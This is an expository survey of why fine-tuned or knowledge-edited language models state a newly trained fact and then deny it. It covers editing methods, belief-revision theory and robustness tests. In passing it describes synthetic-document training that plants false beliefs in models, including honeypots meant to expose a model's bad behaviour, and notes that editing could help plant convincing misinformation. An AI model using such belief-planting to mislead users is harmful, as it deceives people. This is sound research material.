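# Self-contradiction in fine-tuned language models: why a model may deny a new fact it was trained on

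## What it looks like when a model takes back a fact it was taught

Self-refutation is a failure in which a language model states a fact it recently learned and then denies it in the same response. A language model is a program that writes text by predicting it piece by piece; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers can keep training a model after its main training ends, and the new material sometimes contradicts the old. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a contradiction in *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution*. They trained a small open model, Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, to answer that cricket originated in Australia, and then asked it which country the game came from. The model first answered Australia. In the next sentence, it wrote that cricket was "actually created in England", then gave a numbered explanation of the game's English origins and ended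 by giving England as the answer again.

A model trained with another method, CaKE, contradicted itself in a stranger way. The question offered England and Australia as answers and asked the model to describe cricket before choosing. The model described the game, said it was created in Australia, and then marked England as correct because cricket came from "Australia's neighbor, England". The geographical error looks like a by-product of fitting two incompatible answers into one sentence, though one transcript isn't enough to confirm that.

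Both responses begin by stating the new answer plainly, so the training clearly had an effect. But the text that follows contradicts that answer. This is less odd once you know how a model writes.

### How a model writes and where its facts come from

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given everything on the page so far, it computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, selects one, adds it to the page and starts again. The probability of a whole response y₁ … yₙ to a prompt x is therefore a product of separate predictions:

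p(y₁ … yₙ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Once the model has written "Australia", it cannot delete the word, which becomes part of the input for every later token. The model can only correct itself by adding more text, which is why the correction begins with "However". A narrow update can push the probability of "Australia" after the question close to 1 while hardly changing the later factors in the formula, which govern the sentence after the answer.

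The probabilities come from the model's weights, the numbers inside it, of which this Qwen model has more than seven billion. Pretraining sets most of them. Developers run the model over trillions of tokens of books, code and web pages, adjusting the weights after each batch to make the token that came next a little more probable. "England" becomes the likely end of a sentence about the origin of cricket because many texts end it that way, and because many others, about Lord's or village greens, link cricket to England without stating where it began. Nobody enters these facts one at a time. Fine-tuning continues the same process on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Companies use it to turn a text predictor into an assistant (hence the "Instruct" in the model's name), and researchers use it to add new facts.

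Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (cricket, country of origin, England). Li and colleagues write an update that replaces the object as (s, r, o → o′), where o is the old answer, England, and o′ is the new answer, Australia. The model's prior is how strongly it favoured England before the update.

This notation makes success easy to score, perhaps too easy. CounterFact, a standard benchmark of false facts, consists of such triples; a typical update would move the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. According to *Propagating Knowledge Updates to LMs Through Distillation* (2023), the update counts as effective if the model gives Rome a higher probability than Paris after the words "The Eiffel Tower is in". Another score repeats the comparison on a paraphrase, and a third checks that the model still places neighbours such as the Louvre in Paris.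 All of these scores test only the point in the text where the answer goes, so a model that writes "Australia" and takes it back one sentence later can pass.

### Ways of putting in a new fact

Most of the research on this failure comes from knowledge editing, a field that tries to change a chosen fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model. Ordinary fine-tuning is one of the methods the field compares. In the simplest version, a researcher writes the new fact as questions and answers in several wordings, then trains the model on them until it gives the new answer.

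Fine-tuning with low-rank adapters (LoRA) uses fewer computing resources. It freezes each large weight matrix W and trains only a small correction BA, the product of two thin matrices, so that the layer computes with W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-8 correction has 65,536 numbers to train, compared with about 16.8 million in the full matrix. The response about cricket that broke off with "However" came from a model trained with AdaLoRA, a variant that gives higher-rank corrections to the matrices where they matter most. The neighbouring-England response came from CaKE, which also trains on extra examples that use the new fact as one step in a longer piece of reasoning.

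Locate-then-edit methods such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit instead start from the hypothesis that the network's feed-forward layers work like a memory in which a subject's attributes are stored and looked up. ROME computes the new weights directly by solving a constrained least-squares problem, as Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) explain in *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*. Roughly, it finds the matrix that changes other lookups as little as possible while making the lookup for "cricket" return a value that leads to "Australia". MEMIT spreads the change over several layers, and AlphaEdit restricts it to directions that should leave other stored facts unchanged. Some other methods keep the new facts in a separate module beside the original weights.

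In synthetic document fine-tuning (SDF), another language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook pages and papers that treat the new fact as established, and the model trains on them much as it did on web pages. For cricket, these documents would give the sport an invented Australian history. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) compared SDF with AlphaEdit and with the simplest method, writing the fact into the prompt. Prompting doesn't change the model's weights, so the fact influences the model only while it is in the prompt.

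### Outcomes that are easy to confuse

A model trained on the claim that cricket originated in Australia can fail to learn it in several ways, and studies differ in which ones they count. The self-refutation row below paraphrases the AdaLoRA response, and the other rows are made-up examples.

| Outcome | What it would look like for cricket |
|---|---|
| Self-refutation | "Australia. However, it was actually England." |
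| Silent reversion | "England", with no mention of Australia, from a model that answers "Australia" when asked directly |
| Rejecting both answers | "Australia. No, that is incorrect. The right answer is France." |
| Calling the new fact fictional | "Australia, in this fictional scenario. In reality, England." |
| Holding it in one kind of task only | Australia in a quiz, England when checking an essay for errors |
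| Never learned | "England" every time, including to the direct question |

Li and colleagues call self-refutation "epistemic dissonance" and define it narrowly. A second language model judges whether the response asserts the new answer as true, explicitly negates it, and does not return to it. A response does not count if it mentions Australia only to explain why that answer is wrong, wavers but settles on Australia, finds a way to accommodate both countries, or merely repeats itself. Some cases are hard to classify. When asked which sport the position of halfback belongs to, a model edited to answer association football gave that answer, declared American football correct instead, and then added that halfbacks are "more commonly associated with association football". Li and colleagues present this as an example of the failure, but a strict reader could dispute whether the response returns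 to the new answer.

A model can refute itself without returning to the old answer. In one of their cases, the update credited the album *The Unforgettable Fire* to ABBA instead of U2. The edited model garbled the title, named ABBA, called that incorrect, and finished with "The Final Countdown" by a Swedish band. Its final answer was neither ABBA nor U2, but it still met the three-part definition of self-refutation. The cricket model, by contrast, refuted itself and returned to the old answer.

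The denial can also come later in a conversation. Ma and colleagues had GPT-4 play a user who chatted with an edited model and approached the new fact through related topics. In one case, the model had been edited to say that Richard Dawkins wrote Stephen King's novel *Misery*. When the conversation turned to Dawkins's work as a biologist, the model withdrew the claim that he had written the book. Because this reversion happens over several turns, a count of self-refutations within single responses would miss it.

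Silent reversion is harder to spot because the response contains no contradiction. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3-32B, a model that reasons in writing before it answers, that Cassandra Vane heads the government of New York City. Asked directly, one version of the model named Vane. Asked who heads the government in the place where the publisher Grove Press has its headquarters, the same version worked out that the place was New York, considered two real mayors, and answered Eric Adams without ever mentioning Vane. This is a multi-hop question, which requires combining the new fact with another, and the model could use the new fact only when asked directly.

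The Grove Press answer alone doesn't show whether the model took back the fact or never learned it. Gao and colleagues also report a version, trained with other material on the same update, that wrote "I don't recall any mayor changes in NYC recently" and also answered Adams. They read this as a failure to learn the fact in the first place. Asking about the fact directly distinguishes the two cases, so Li and colleagues leave out of their self-refutation rate every update that the model never states when asked directly. Otherwise a method that taught nothing would get a perfect score for consistency. Among the remaining updates, the AdaLoRA-trained Qwen model refuted itself on between 29% and 42%, depending on the set of questions.

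Models sometimes call the new fact fictional, and sometimes they call real people fictional. Gao and colleagues observed the first kind of response. In one of their updates, the new fact was that Harry Kendall Thaw, an American millionaire who died in 1947, was married to the Indian film director Vishal Bhardwaj. The model recalled the marriage while reasoning, remarked that it should be fictional, and went back to Thaw's actual wife, Evelyn Nesbit. The New York model also noted that its information about Vane might be "hypothetical or fictional", but it still gave her name as the answer. Ma and colleagues found that their edited model declared real people to be invented. In one conversation it described the actress Ellie Kemper as a character played by Elizabeth Banks, which is a new false statement about the world and a worse error than doubting the edit.

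Slocum and colleagues give the clearest case of a model using a taught fact in one task and rejecting it in another. They used SDF to teach Llama 3.3 70B that gravity weakens with the cube of distance (it weakens with the square). The model applied the cube law when solving physics problems, which on its own would have suggested that the update had succeeded. But when shown a text that made the same claim and asked what was wrong with it, the model could identify the cube law as false.

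### Why the test facts are usually false

Cricket did begin in England, so the model that took back its claim about Australia ended up with the correct answer. This is normal in this research because most of the test updates are counterfactual, meaning they teach something false. Most of the models are open and have between 7 and 70 billion weights.

Researchers use falsehoods because showing that training changed an answer requires a new answer that the model did not already favour, and true updates often fail this test. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) points out that unedited models often already give high scores to the correct new answer. A model is very unlikely to do so when the new answer is false, so, as *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (2024) argues, a correct response after the edit is good evidence that the edit worked. Li and colleagues ran into the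 problem with true updates when they used MQuAKE, a benchmark of multi-hop questions with one part built on false facts and another on real changes such as new heads of government. Before any editing, their Qwen model correctly answered 60.8% of the two-step questions about real changes, against 1.5% of those about false ones. Its pretraining had probably already included much of the "new" information. CounterFact remains in use for similar reasons, and is still among the main test sets in *FisherEdit* (2026).

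The drawback is that many of these facts are absurd. Benchmarks often pick the new object at random, so one update makes Swedish the official language of Japan. If a model takes back that fact, this is weak evidence about whether it would take back a change of prime minister. Gao and colleagues tried to avoid this problem with a set of plausible updates, in which invented people take over real offices. One of them is Cassandra Vane, a new mayor who can't have appeared in any model's pretraining data.

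Whether a denial does harm depends on the fact. Someone who asks where cricket comes from is better off with a model that corrects itself to England. Li and colleagues acknowledge as much when they warn that a method that removes the contradiction could also help someone plant convincing misinformation. With a true update the same behaviour misleads. In another of their cases the update replaced Nicola Sturgeon with Humza Yousaf as head of the Scottish government, a change that really took place in March 2023. The edited model named Yousaf as the current head, then wrote that he did not hold the title of First Minister, and settled on Sturgeon. (Yousaf himself left office in May 2024, so even the model that accepted the update would need another.)

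Some research aims to give a model a false belief. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* lists several such uses of SDF, including unlearning, where false information displaces dangerous knowledge, and honeypots, which are staged situations meant to expose a model's bad behaviour. In these cases, the experiment fails if the model takes back the planted fact, even though the model is telling the truth.

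The cricket and Scotland responses follow the same pattern. Neither model could look up which claim was right, and both gave the answer that earlier training had made more probable. Experiments with false facts can therefore show how strongly earlier training resists new training, but they are much less useful for estimating how often a user would get a wrong answer.

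## Why training on a fact can leave the old belief standing

The simplest explanation for self-refutation lies in the quantity that training optimises. When a researcher fine-tunes a model to answer "Australia" to the question of where cricket began, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce a number called the loss:

L = −log p(Australia | question)

Training lowers the loss by making the new answer more probable. The loss doesn't cover the sentence after the answer, so that sentence can still reflect the old associations. Li and colleagues make this argument about most knowledge editing.

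Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Suppose that before training the model answers "Australia" with probability 0.001, and that when it does, it retracts the answer 30% of the time. Training raises the first probability to 0.99 and leaves the second where it was. The share of all responses that contradict themselves then changes as follows:

before: 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003

after: 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.297

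After training, the model scores 99% on a test that checks only its answer, but about 30% of its responses contradict themselves, up from 3 in 10,000. Its tendency to retract the answer "Australia" hasn't changed. Nobody would have noticed this tendency before training because the model almost never wrote "Australia".

Real training won't leave the 0.3 exactly where it was, because the same weights compute every factor. A change that makes "Australia" more likely after the question also shifts the probabilities of what comes next. Li and colleagues made an unedited model begin with the new answer and found that it refuted itself more often than edited models did. This suggests that some of the training carries over to the text after the answer, though the loss doesn't control how much.

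A model can also look consistent because it stops before it would contradict itself. Question-and-answer training examples often end right after the answer with a marker that ends the response, and the model learns to produce that marker too. Li and colleagues add "Let's think step by step" to their test questions to avoid one-word answers, which makes the responses long enough to include any retraction.

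An obvious remedy is to train on longer texts whose later sentences support the new answer, since the loss then includes terms for those sentences too. (The evidence on varied documents comes later.) But someone has to decide what to write in those sentences, such as what happened at Lord's and why English villages had cricket greens if cricket began in Australia. Long before anyone edited a language model, philosophers and logicians were asking how far other beliefs should change when one belief does.

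### What revising a belief involves

*Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (Quine, 1951) compares a person's beliefs to a fabric that touches experience only along its edges. The beliefs are logically connected, so changing one means changing others, but the person has some choice about which ones. A historian shown an old Australian document about cricket could revise the early history of the game, or could keep believing that it began in England and call the document a forgery. Quine held that a person can keep any statement "come what may" by adjusting enough of the rest, and that no statement is immune to revision. In practice, people change as little as they can. Someone who finds no brick houses on Elm Street gives up the belief that there were some rather than revising physics.

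Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985), in *On the logic of theory change*, gave this choice a mathematical form, which logicians call AGM after the three initials. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains, AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set K of sentences that includes everything that follows logically from them. Expansion, K + p, adds a sentence p with its consequences and removes nothing. Contraction, K ÷ p, removes enough sentences that the rest no longer imply p. Revision, K \* p, adds p and keeps the set consistent, and AGM builds it from the other two operations:

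K \* p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept a new claim p, a person first gives up whatever implies ¬p ("not p"), and only then adds p.

Suppose the relevant beliefs are "cricket began in England" and "a game begins in only one country". Together they imply that cricket did not begin in Australia, so giving up that conclusion means giving up at least one of them. AGM takes the largest subsets of K that don't imply the conclusion, selects the best of them, and keeps only the beliefs that all the selected subsets share. One way to choose the best is to rank beliefs by how useful they are in explaining other things, a ranking called epistemic entrenchment. The rule about games explains more than the single fact about cricket, so AGM removes the belief that cricket began in England.

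Training on a question and its answer looks more like expansion alone, because it adds Australia without removing England. In AGM, K would then contain every sentence in the language, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every sentence. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the requirement that K include all its consequences an "unrealistic idealization", and describes a looser model, the belief base, that drops it. A belief base can contain a contradiction without containing everything else. One way of revising it, external revision, adds the new sentence first and removes the conflict afterwards, so in between the person believes both p and ¬p. The self-refuting cricket model resembles an external revision that stopped after the first step.

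The encyclopedia also separates learning something new about an unchanged world from learning that the world has changed. Logicians call the first "revision" and the second "updating", though elsewhere this account uses "update" for both. If cricket began in Australia, England was always the wrong answer. But when Humza Yousaf replaced Nicola Sturgeon, "Sturgeon heads the Scottish government" had been true, and it remained true of the earlier date. One way to handle such changes is to attach a time to each sentence, so that the old and new answers don't conflict. A bare training pair of question and answer has no date, so it doesn't show whether the model's old answer was a mistake or is just out of date.

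### What rational revision would mean for a language model

Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, ask whether standards like these apply to language models at all, and list twelve unsolved problems, several of which concern the edit request. A typical request consists of the words "The Space Needle is in" and the desired ending "London", with no source, evidence or conversation around it, whereas a person told this would want to know who had said so.

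The consequences of an edit can be unclear even to an ideally rational reader. If Barack Obama and Justin Trudeau turned out to be from the same country, it could be the United States, Canada or somewhere else. The right conclusion also depends on the reader's other beliefs, so two people can rationally draw different conclusions from the same evidence. Hase and colleagues knew of no earlier work on model editing that considered a model's background beliefs when judging its behaviour after an edit.

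Hase and colleagues challenge the training method most directly when they ask why a few training steps that raise the probability of "Cowboy Carter" after "Beyoncé's last studio album is" should amount to a rational change of mind about Beyoncé. Pretraining uses a fixed body of text, and the later training towards truthful answers uses a fixed set of human judgements. Neither requires the model to reconcile new information with its existing beliefs, so it may never have learned a procedure for doing this, and more next-word prediction is unlikely to trigger one. They also mention contrary evidence from one line of work, in which models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from data that had better predicted later data. This looks like a rudimentary preference for reliable sources.

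To measure how far editing falls short, they built a small artificial world where they could compute the right response to an edit. They generated a corpus of 204 million tokens about people and things from the Wikidata database, with hand-written dependencies, such as a person's place of study affecting their likely occupation. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on the corpus from scratch and fitted a Bayesian model to the same sentences as a stand-in for a rational agent. Then they edited the language model by fine-tuning it with a rank-1 adapter and compared it with the Bayesian model.

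One edit changed the university that the writer Grace Stone Coates attended. In the Bayesian model, this changed her most likely occupation from "Hollywood producer" to "politician". The language model learned the new university but did not update her occupation. Across all the edits that should have changed a second answer in this way, the edited language model gave the new fact every time but got the second answer right only 1% of the time. It could also assign a high probability to a sentence but not to the same sentence followed by "is true".

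This is strong evidence that an edit can change the target fact without changing related beliefs, though it comes from a very small model. Some of the incoherence also predates the editing. The model's probabilities for a sentence and its negation should sum to 1, but they missed by an average of 0.22 before the edits and 0.23 after, and the model seems never to have learned what words like "not" meant. The experiment measured beliefs that should have changed but didn't. A model could draw on such beliefs to contradict its new answer in a later sentence, but the experiment did not test for this kind of self-refutation.

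### An edit with no stated limit

In *EVEDIT*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual form of an edit is logically defective before any training starts. Suppose an edit moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, and the model already believes that Rome is in Italy and that the Eiffel Tower is in France. The edit is consistent with either belief alone, but all three statements can't be true together. At least one has to be given up, and the edit doesn't specify which one.

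Liu and colleagues call the old beliefs that stay fixed during an edit its deduction anchor. The editing boundary is everything that follows from the anchor and the edit together. A proper edit deletes each old belief that the boundary contradicts, adds the new fact, and works out the consequences. They say much of the earlier research in effect assumes an empty anchor, so an edit removes only the beliefs it contradicts on its own, such as the tower being in Paris. The beliefs about Italy and France both survive, which leaves the edited set of beliefs inconsistent.

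Another assumption is that the anchor contains every old belief that the edit doesn't refute on its own. This also fails, because the anchor then includes both the Italian and the French belief, so it conflicts with the edit from the start. In classical logic, the boundary then contains every sentence, including the denial of each old belief, so it can't be used to decide which old beliefs to delete.

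They prove that a workable anchor exists for edits of this kind. One can build it by starting with an old belief that fits the edit, then going through the others in order and keeping each one that is compatible with everything kept so far. The result depends on the order. If "Rome is in Italy" comes first, the resulting beliefs place the tower in Italy, whereas if "the Eiffel Tower is in France" comes first, they place Rome in France. This is the same latitude of choice that Quine described, and the resulting sets are much like the largest compatible subsets in AGM.

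Their solution is to describe an event instead of just stating the new fact. They rewrote about 15,000 CounterFact updates this way. In one, the musician Toko Yasuda plays the violin professionally until 2023 and takes up the piano in 2024, so the old answer is still true of her past. They also wrote questions that the event doesn't answer, such as how many hours a day she practised, to which a model should reply that it doesn't know.

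The event descriptions didn't solve the training problem. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 events at once, Llama 2 7B scored 0.32 out of 1 on an automatic measure of consistency with the event, slightly below the unedited model's 0.36. Training the model to recite the event before answering raised the score to 0.52, but it still recognised open questions poorly, with an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) of about 0.3.

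How much of the logical argument applies to a real model depends on whether the model's knowledge includes everything deducible from it. Liu and colleagues assume that it does, but concede that this "may be only approximately true". The evidence suggests that it often isn't even approximately true. The model that had learned of Cassandra Vane's appointment still answered "Eric Adams" to the question about Grove Press, when its knowledge implied that the answer was Vane. The cricket model held two incompatible answers but did not go on to assert everything, even though anything can be deduced from a contradiction.

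Liu and colleagues expect a milder effect in practice, with the model becoming unsure. They count a model as knowing a fact if it gives the right answer to a test question with a probability above a threshold, which is set higher than one half. Two conflicting answers to the same question can't both pass, so they predict that both will fall below the threshold. To check this, they told models that one city was near another in a different country and then asked which country the first city was in. The models became less certain, and the drop appeared larger in models that reason better.

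EVEDIT put the false statement in the prompt without changing the weights, so its test shows how an unedited model responds to a puzzling claim. A trained model may behave quite differently. The threshold for knowing a fact also applies only to the answer, so a cricket model that gives "Australia" with probability 0.99 counts as knowing it, whatever it writes next. The argument therefore establishes that an edit alone leaves open which other changes to make, but not that a model will detect this. In EVEDIT's logic, the problem comes from drawing every consequence of the edit. A self-refuting model may instead keep both answers because training never worked out the consequences of either.

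### When denial is the reasonable response

AGM requires that the new sentence always be accepted. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is the most controversial of AGM's basic rules for revision, since a sensible person finds some claims too implausible to accept. In an alternative called credibility-limited revision, the person revises as in AGM if the claim belongs to a set of credible sentences, and otherwise keeps their beliefs unchanged.

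Probability theory gives a more gradual version. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on a claim by the strength of each new piece of evidence:

odds after = odds before × strength of report 1 × strength of report 2 × …

The strength of a report is how much more likely it would be to appear if the claim were true than if it were false. Suppose the odds against an Australian origin for cricket are 10,000 to 1, and each report supporting it has a strength of 10. After one report, the odds are still 1,000 to 1 against, so it is reasonable to keep answering "England". Four independent reports bring the odds to even, because 10 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 10,000, and six bring them to 100 to 1 in favour.

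How much repeated reports should shift the odds depends largely on whether they are independent. If a thousand websites copy one report, the copies would exist whether or not the original was right, so they count as one report and the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 against the claim. The same holds for a thousand synthetic documents written from a single false sentence. A reader who knew their origin would treat them as one report, and would probably shift the odds by less than a factor of ten.

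A real change of office is far more plausible to begin with. First Ministers change, and someone whose information is a few years old should accept that Sturgeon has left office after reading one decent news story. Denying that update is therefore much harder to defend than denying the cricket claim. Hase and colleagues add that the right behaviour depends on who is asking for the change. A developer correcting an error wants the model to accept the correction, but a model talking to the public should resist some of what people tell it. One form of resistance they mention is a model's ability to express doubts about text it has just written, which is uncomfortably close to self-refutation.

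Still, none of these theories supports the cricket response. A person who rejects the Australian claim would answer "England", perhaps adding that some people say otherwise. A person who thinks the claim is as likely to be true as false would admit to being unsure. Neither would answer "Australia" and then deny it, so even if keeping the old answer is reasonable, that doesn't make the whole response reasonable.

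Training differs from weighing evidence in several ways. Each pass over a training example raises the model's score for the new answer in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability it already gives that answer. This quantity does not depend on who made the claim or whether the example is a copy, so even a thousandth copy raises the score, though by less. In the invented example above, training took the new answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.99, which multiplies its odds by about 99,000. A rational reader would need roughly five independent reports, each multiplying the odds by ten, to move that far, whereas the model could do so after repeated training on one unsourced sentence.

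Even the ideal Bayesian agent described by Hase and colleagues counts every sentence as a separate observation, including copies. If there are two possible countries and the agent has seen 100 sentences in favour of England, it would need 1,918 in favour of Australia to give Australia a probability of 95%. Hase and colleagues avoid the question of sources by assigning each edit a weight in advance.

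Updating by Bayes' rule changes the odds that a claim is true, and with them the answer to every question that depends on it. Gradient training instead changes the probability of particular words after particular words, so the same fine-tuning can make the trained answer more probable than the evidence warrants while barely changing what the model writes one sentence later.

### A stored record or a pattern of behaviour

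All of this assumes that a language model has beliefs, and researchers mean different things by the word. On one view, a belief is a record stored in one place, like an entry in a database, and locate-then-edit methods rest on this idea. Hase and colleagues point out that nobody expects a database to keep its entries consistent. If two entries conflict, the people who maintain the database are at fault.

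The simplest form of this view has trouble explaining self-refutation. If the model read its answer from a single record, and training had overwritten that record, England should not reappear one sentence later. A defender can reply that the model holds several copies of the fact and training changed only one, or that England can be recovered from related facts about Lord's and village greens. Both replies are plausible, but they remove much of the view's appeal, because changing the belief would then require finding every copy and every related fact. Measurements inside the network, discussed later, bear on whether facts are stored in specific places at all.

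On the other view, a model believes that cricket began in Australia if it behaves accordingly across many tasks, such as answering the quiz question, explaining the game's history, and correcting an essay that names England. Belief in this sense comes in degrees, so the Llama model that used the cube law of gravity in one task and rejected it in another partly believed it. There may be no further fact about what it "really" believed. On this view, a model refutes itself when training has changed only some of its behavior and both the old and new behavior appear in the same response.

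This view fits the training argument well, since fine-tuning on one kind of question changes behaviour on that kind of question first. Its weakness is that a model playing a character who thinks cricket is Australian would pass many of the same tests as a model that believed it. Hase and colleagues discuss a related proposal, that a language model has no beliefs of its own and instead simulates the many authors of its training text, each with their own beliefs. An edit would then change what one simulated author thinks, and a differently worded question might bring up another author. They note that training towards truthful answers pushes models to present a single, fairly coherent view of the world, but how far it succeeds is unknown.

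The two views lead to different tests. Someone who thinks of beliefs as records should look for a change at one place in the network that makes the new answer hold in every task. Someone who thinks of them as patterns should measure how many tasks the new answer holds in, and asking a single direct question is among the least informative tests. Hase and colleagues warn that a failure in either kind of test is hard to interpret. The editing method may be at fault, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may just be reproducing its pretraining text, in which cricket comes from England.

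## How often edited models contradict themselves in tests

Published rates of self-contradiction and reversion in edited models range from about 4% to 85%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how researchers score the tests and how much they pressure the model. Some count conversations, some count answers to a single prompt, and some mark a whole update as a failure if any one of several responses is wrong. A few ask a plain question, while others mention the old answer first or tell the model it is mistaken.

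### Conversations and objections

In 2024, Ma and colleagues used MEMIT to make 50 counterfactual edits to Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time, and kept only edits that had worked. They then staged conversations in which GPT-4 played the user. They instructed GPT-4 to sound like an ordinary person, to stop after five turns and not to give the answer away at the start. The instructions included an example in which an edit turns the basketball player Jordan into a baseball player. GPT-4 would first ask what Jordan was famous for, to check that the edit had worked. It might then ask whether the model had heard of the king of basketball, and it would finish by asking whether Jordan played basketball or baseball. Human annotators read the conversations afterwards.

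In 38% of the conversations (19 of 50), the model gave the new answer, later denied it, and went back to the old one. In another 22%, it denied the new answer but did not settle on either answer. With only 50 conversations, the true rate of reversion could be anywhere from about 26% to 52%, even if the edits were a random sample.

These conversations were also more difficult tests than ordinary ones, because GPT-4's questions probed for confusion. Its closing question named both answers, so the edited model could have taken the old answer from the question. The annotators also found invented facts in 78% of the conversations, including a claim that the United Kingdom borders China "across the Pacific Ocean". Some of the denials may therefore have occurred because the small model had become generally unreliable after editing, and not because the old answer in particular persisted. Ma and colleagues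 do show that the unedited model, given the same questions about who wrote *Misery*, answered Stephen King throughout, which is reassuring but covers only one conversation.

Their other test was much larger and cruder. They edited facts from CounterFact and then followed the new answer with an objection. One version of the objection said that the answer contradicted the user's understanding and had to be something else. The other named the old answer and then supplied the model's surrender as well ("Yes! you are right. I apologize for any confusion"), before asking for the corrected answer. A program searched the model's reply for the new answer and the old one. These are the results for Llama-2-7B-chat:

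| Editing method | New answer when asked plainly | New answer after an objection | Old answer after an objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 99.9% | 16.9% | 40.7% |
| MEMIT | 99.9% | 24.2% | 33.9% |
| SERAC | 100.0% | 9.0% | 40.8% |
| IKE | 99.7% | 1.3% | 49.3% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0% | 7.1% | 42.7% |

SERAC keeps its edits in an external memory and uses a classifier to decide whether a question concerns one of them. IKE changes no weights and adds the new fact to the prompt, along with examples of how to use it.

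The objections make it hard to tell whether ROME's fall from 99.9% to 16.9% means the edit collapsed. A model continuing a text in which it has already apologised and agreed with the user is likely to give the old answer, whatever its weights contain. IKE did worst even though the new fact was in its prompt. Ma and colleagues don't report results separately for the two objections, so it is unclear how many of the reversions came from the one that supplies the old answer.

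There was no control in which an unedited model faced the same objections to facts from its original training. Chat models often give in to a confident user, so without this comparison we can't tell how much of the drop is due to editing. When Ma and colleagues added a step meant to separate the actual question from the text around it, ROME's accuracy after an objection rose from 16.9% to 75.5%, which suggests that many of the edits were intact even when the model answered wrongly.

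Another experiment in the same work, in which nobody objected to the model's answers, is better evidence that the old answer can return unprompted. Ma and colleagues put a Wikipedia passage about the subject before the question, with the old answer removed from the passage. ROME's accuracy still fell to 55.7%, and the old answer appeared in 26.3% of the replies. For MEMIT, the figures were 81.2% and 14.5%. When the question then referred to the subject only by a pronoun, ROME gave the new answer 21.3% of the time and the old one 34.9%. Related facts about the subject were apparently enough to bring back the old answer.

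The larger, 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 kept the new answer more often after objections, in 44.8% of cases when edited with ROME and 58.7% with MEMIT, although it gave the old answer about as often as before. Objections also affected edits based on real changes. When Ma and colleagues used ROME to update GPT-J, an older model, with facts that had changed between 2021 and 2023, its accuracy fell from 100% to 46.3%.

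Researchers still use these objections. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) uses both as a standard robustness check and keeps the scripted apology. *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that edits held up less well when a user challenged them outright. It also extended the challenge to three turns, in which the user asks about the edited matter, contradicts the model's answer, and then contradicts it again in different words. This design is fairer because the model writes any concession itself.

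### Prompts that mention the old answer

A user can also bring up the old answer without disputing the new one. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call an edit superficial if the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old answer once certain text comes before it. If f′ is the edited model, x the prompt, a the added text and ⊕ the joining of the two, an edit from o to o′ is superficial when

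f′(x) = o′ but f′(a ⊕ x) = o

The tests used three kinds of added text. For an edit that changes the President of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump, the added text could be a Wikipedia summary of Biden of up to three sentences, Biden's name repeated several times, or the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" None of these includes a statement that Trump is the wrong answer, and the repeated name makes no statement at all.

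On LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, the Wikipedia summary brought back the old answer for 72.5% of the prompts after editing with AlphaEdit, 52.7% after MEMIT and 49.5% after ordinary fine-tuning. By the usual probability score, every one of the AlphaEdit edits had succeeded. The question about Biden brought back the old answer less often than the summary did, at rates between 29% and 40% across seven methods.

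The 72.5% figure comes from test cases on which at least one other editing method had already failed, so it is not the share of AlphaEdit's edits that are superficial. Xie and colleagues started with facts that the unedited model already stated correctly. They edited each fact with ROME, added the prefixes, and kept the cases in which the old answer came back. They repeated this with MEMIT and with MEND, an editing method that uses a second network to compute the weight changes, and merged the results.

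Suppose, with invented numbers, that they began with 1,000 edits and the prefixes worked on 60 of them. If AlphaEdit then reverted on 72.5% of those 60, it would have failed on about 44 edits, or 4.4% of the original 1,000, plus an unknown number of the 940 that nobody tested with AlphaEdit. The filtered rate shows that when one method fails on a case, others tend to fail on it too, including a newer method that had no part in the selection. It doesn't measure how often an arbitrary edit would fail.

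The test is also small, so the decimal places in its results overstate their precision. The percentages for the Wikipedia prefix on this model all fit a set of 59 edits and 91 prompts, which would make AlphaEdit's result 66 out of 91. AlphaEdit did worse than MEMIT on this model, but not on every model. On Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the old answer returned for 74.2% of prompts after MEMIT and 72.6% after AlphaEdit.

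Xie and colleagues measured silent reversion, since they scored only the answer that followed the prompt, and they trace it to attention modules in the model's later layers. Their result matters for self-refutation because a model's own text might trigger the same reversion during a long response. An edited model that writes a paragraph on the history of cricket is likely to mention England, and that mention could then act as a prefix that undoes the edit, as the Wikipedia summary did.

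### Putting "not" in the prompt

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025, a different group from the Liu and colleagues who wrote EVEDIT) looked for the opposite fault in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, a new answer that appears where it shouldn't. They suspected that locate-then-edit methods merely link the subject to the new answer, regardless of the words in between. One of their edits changes the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. An edited model should write "English" after "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", but something else if the prompt ends with "is not".

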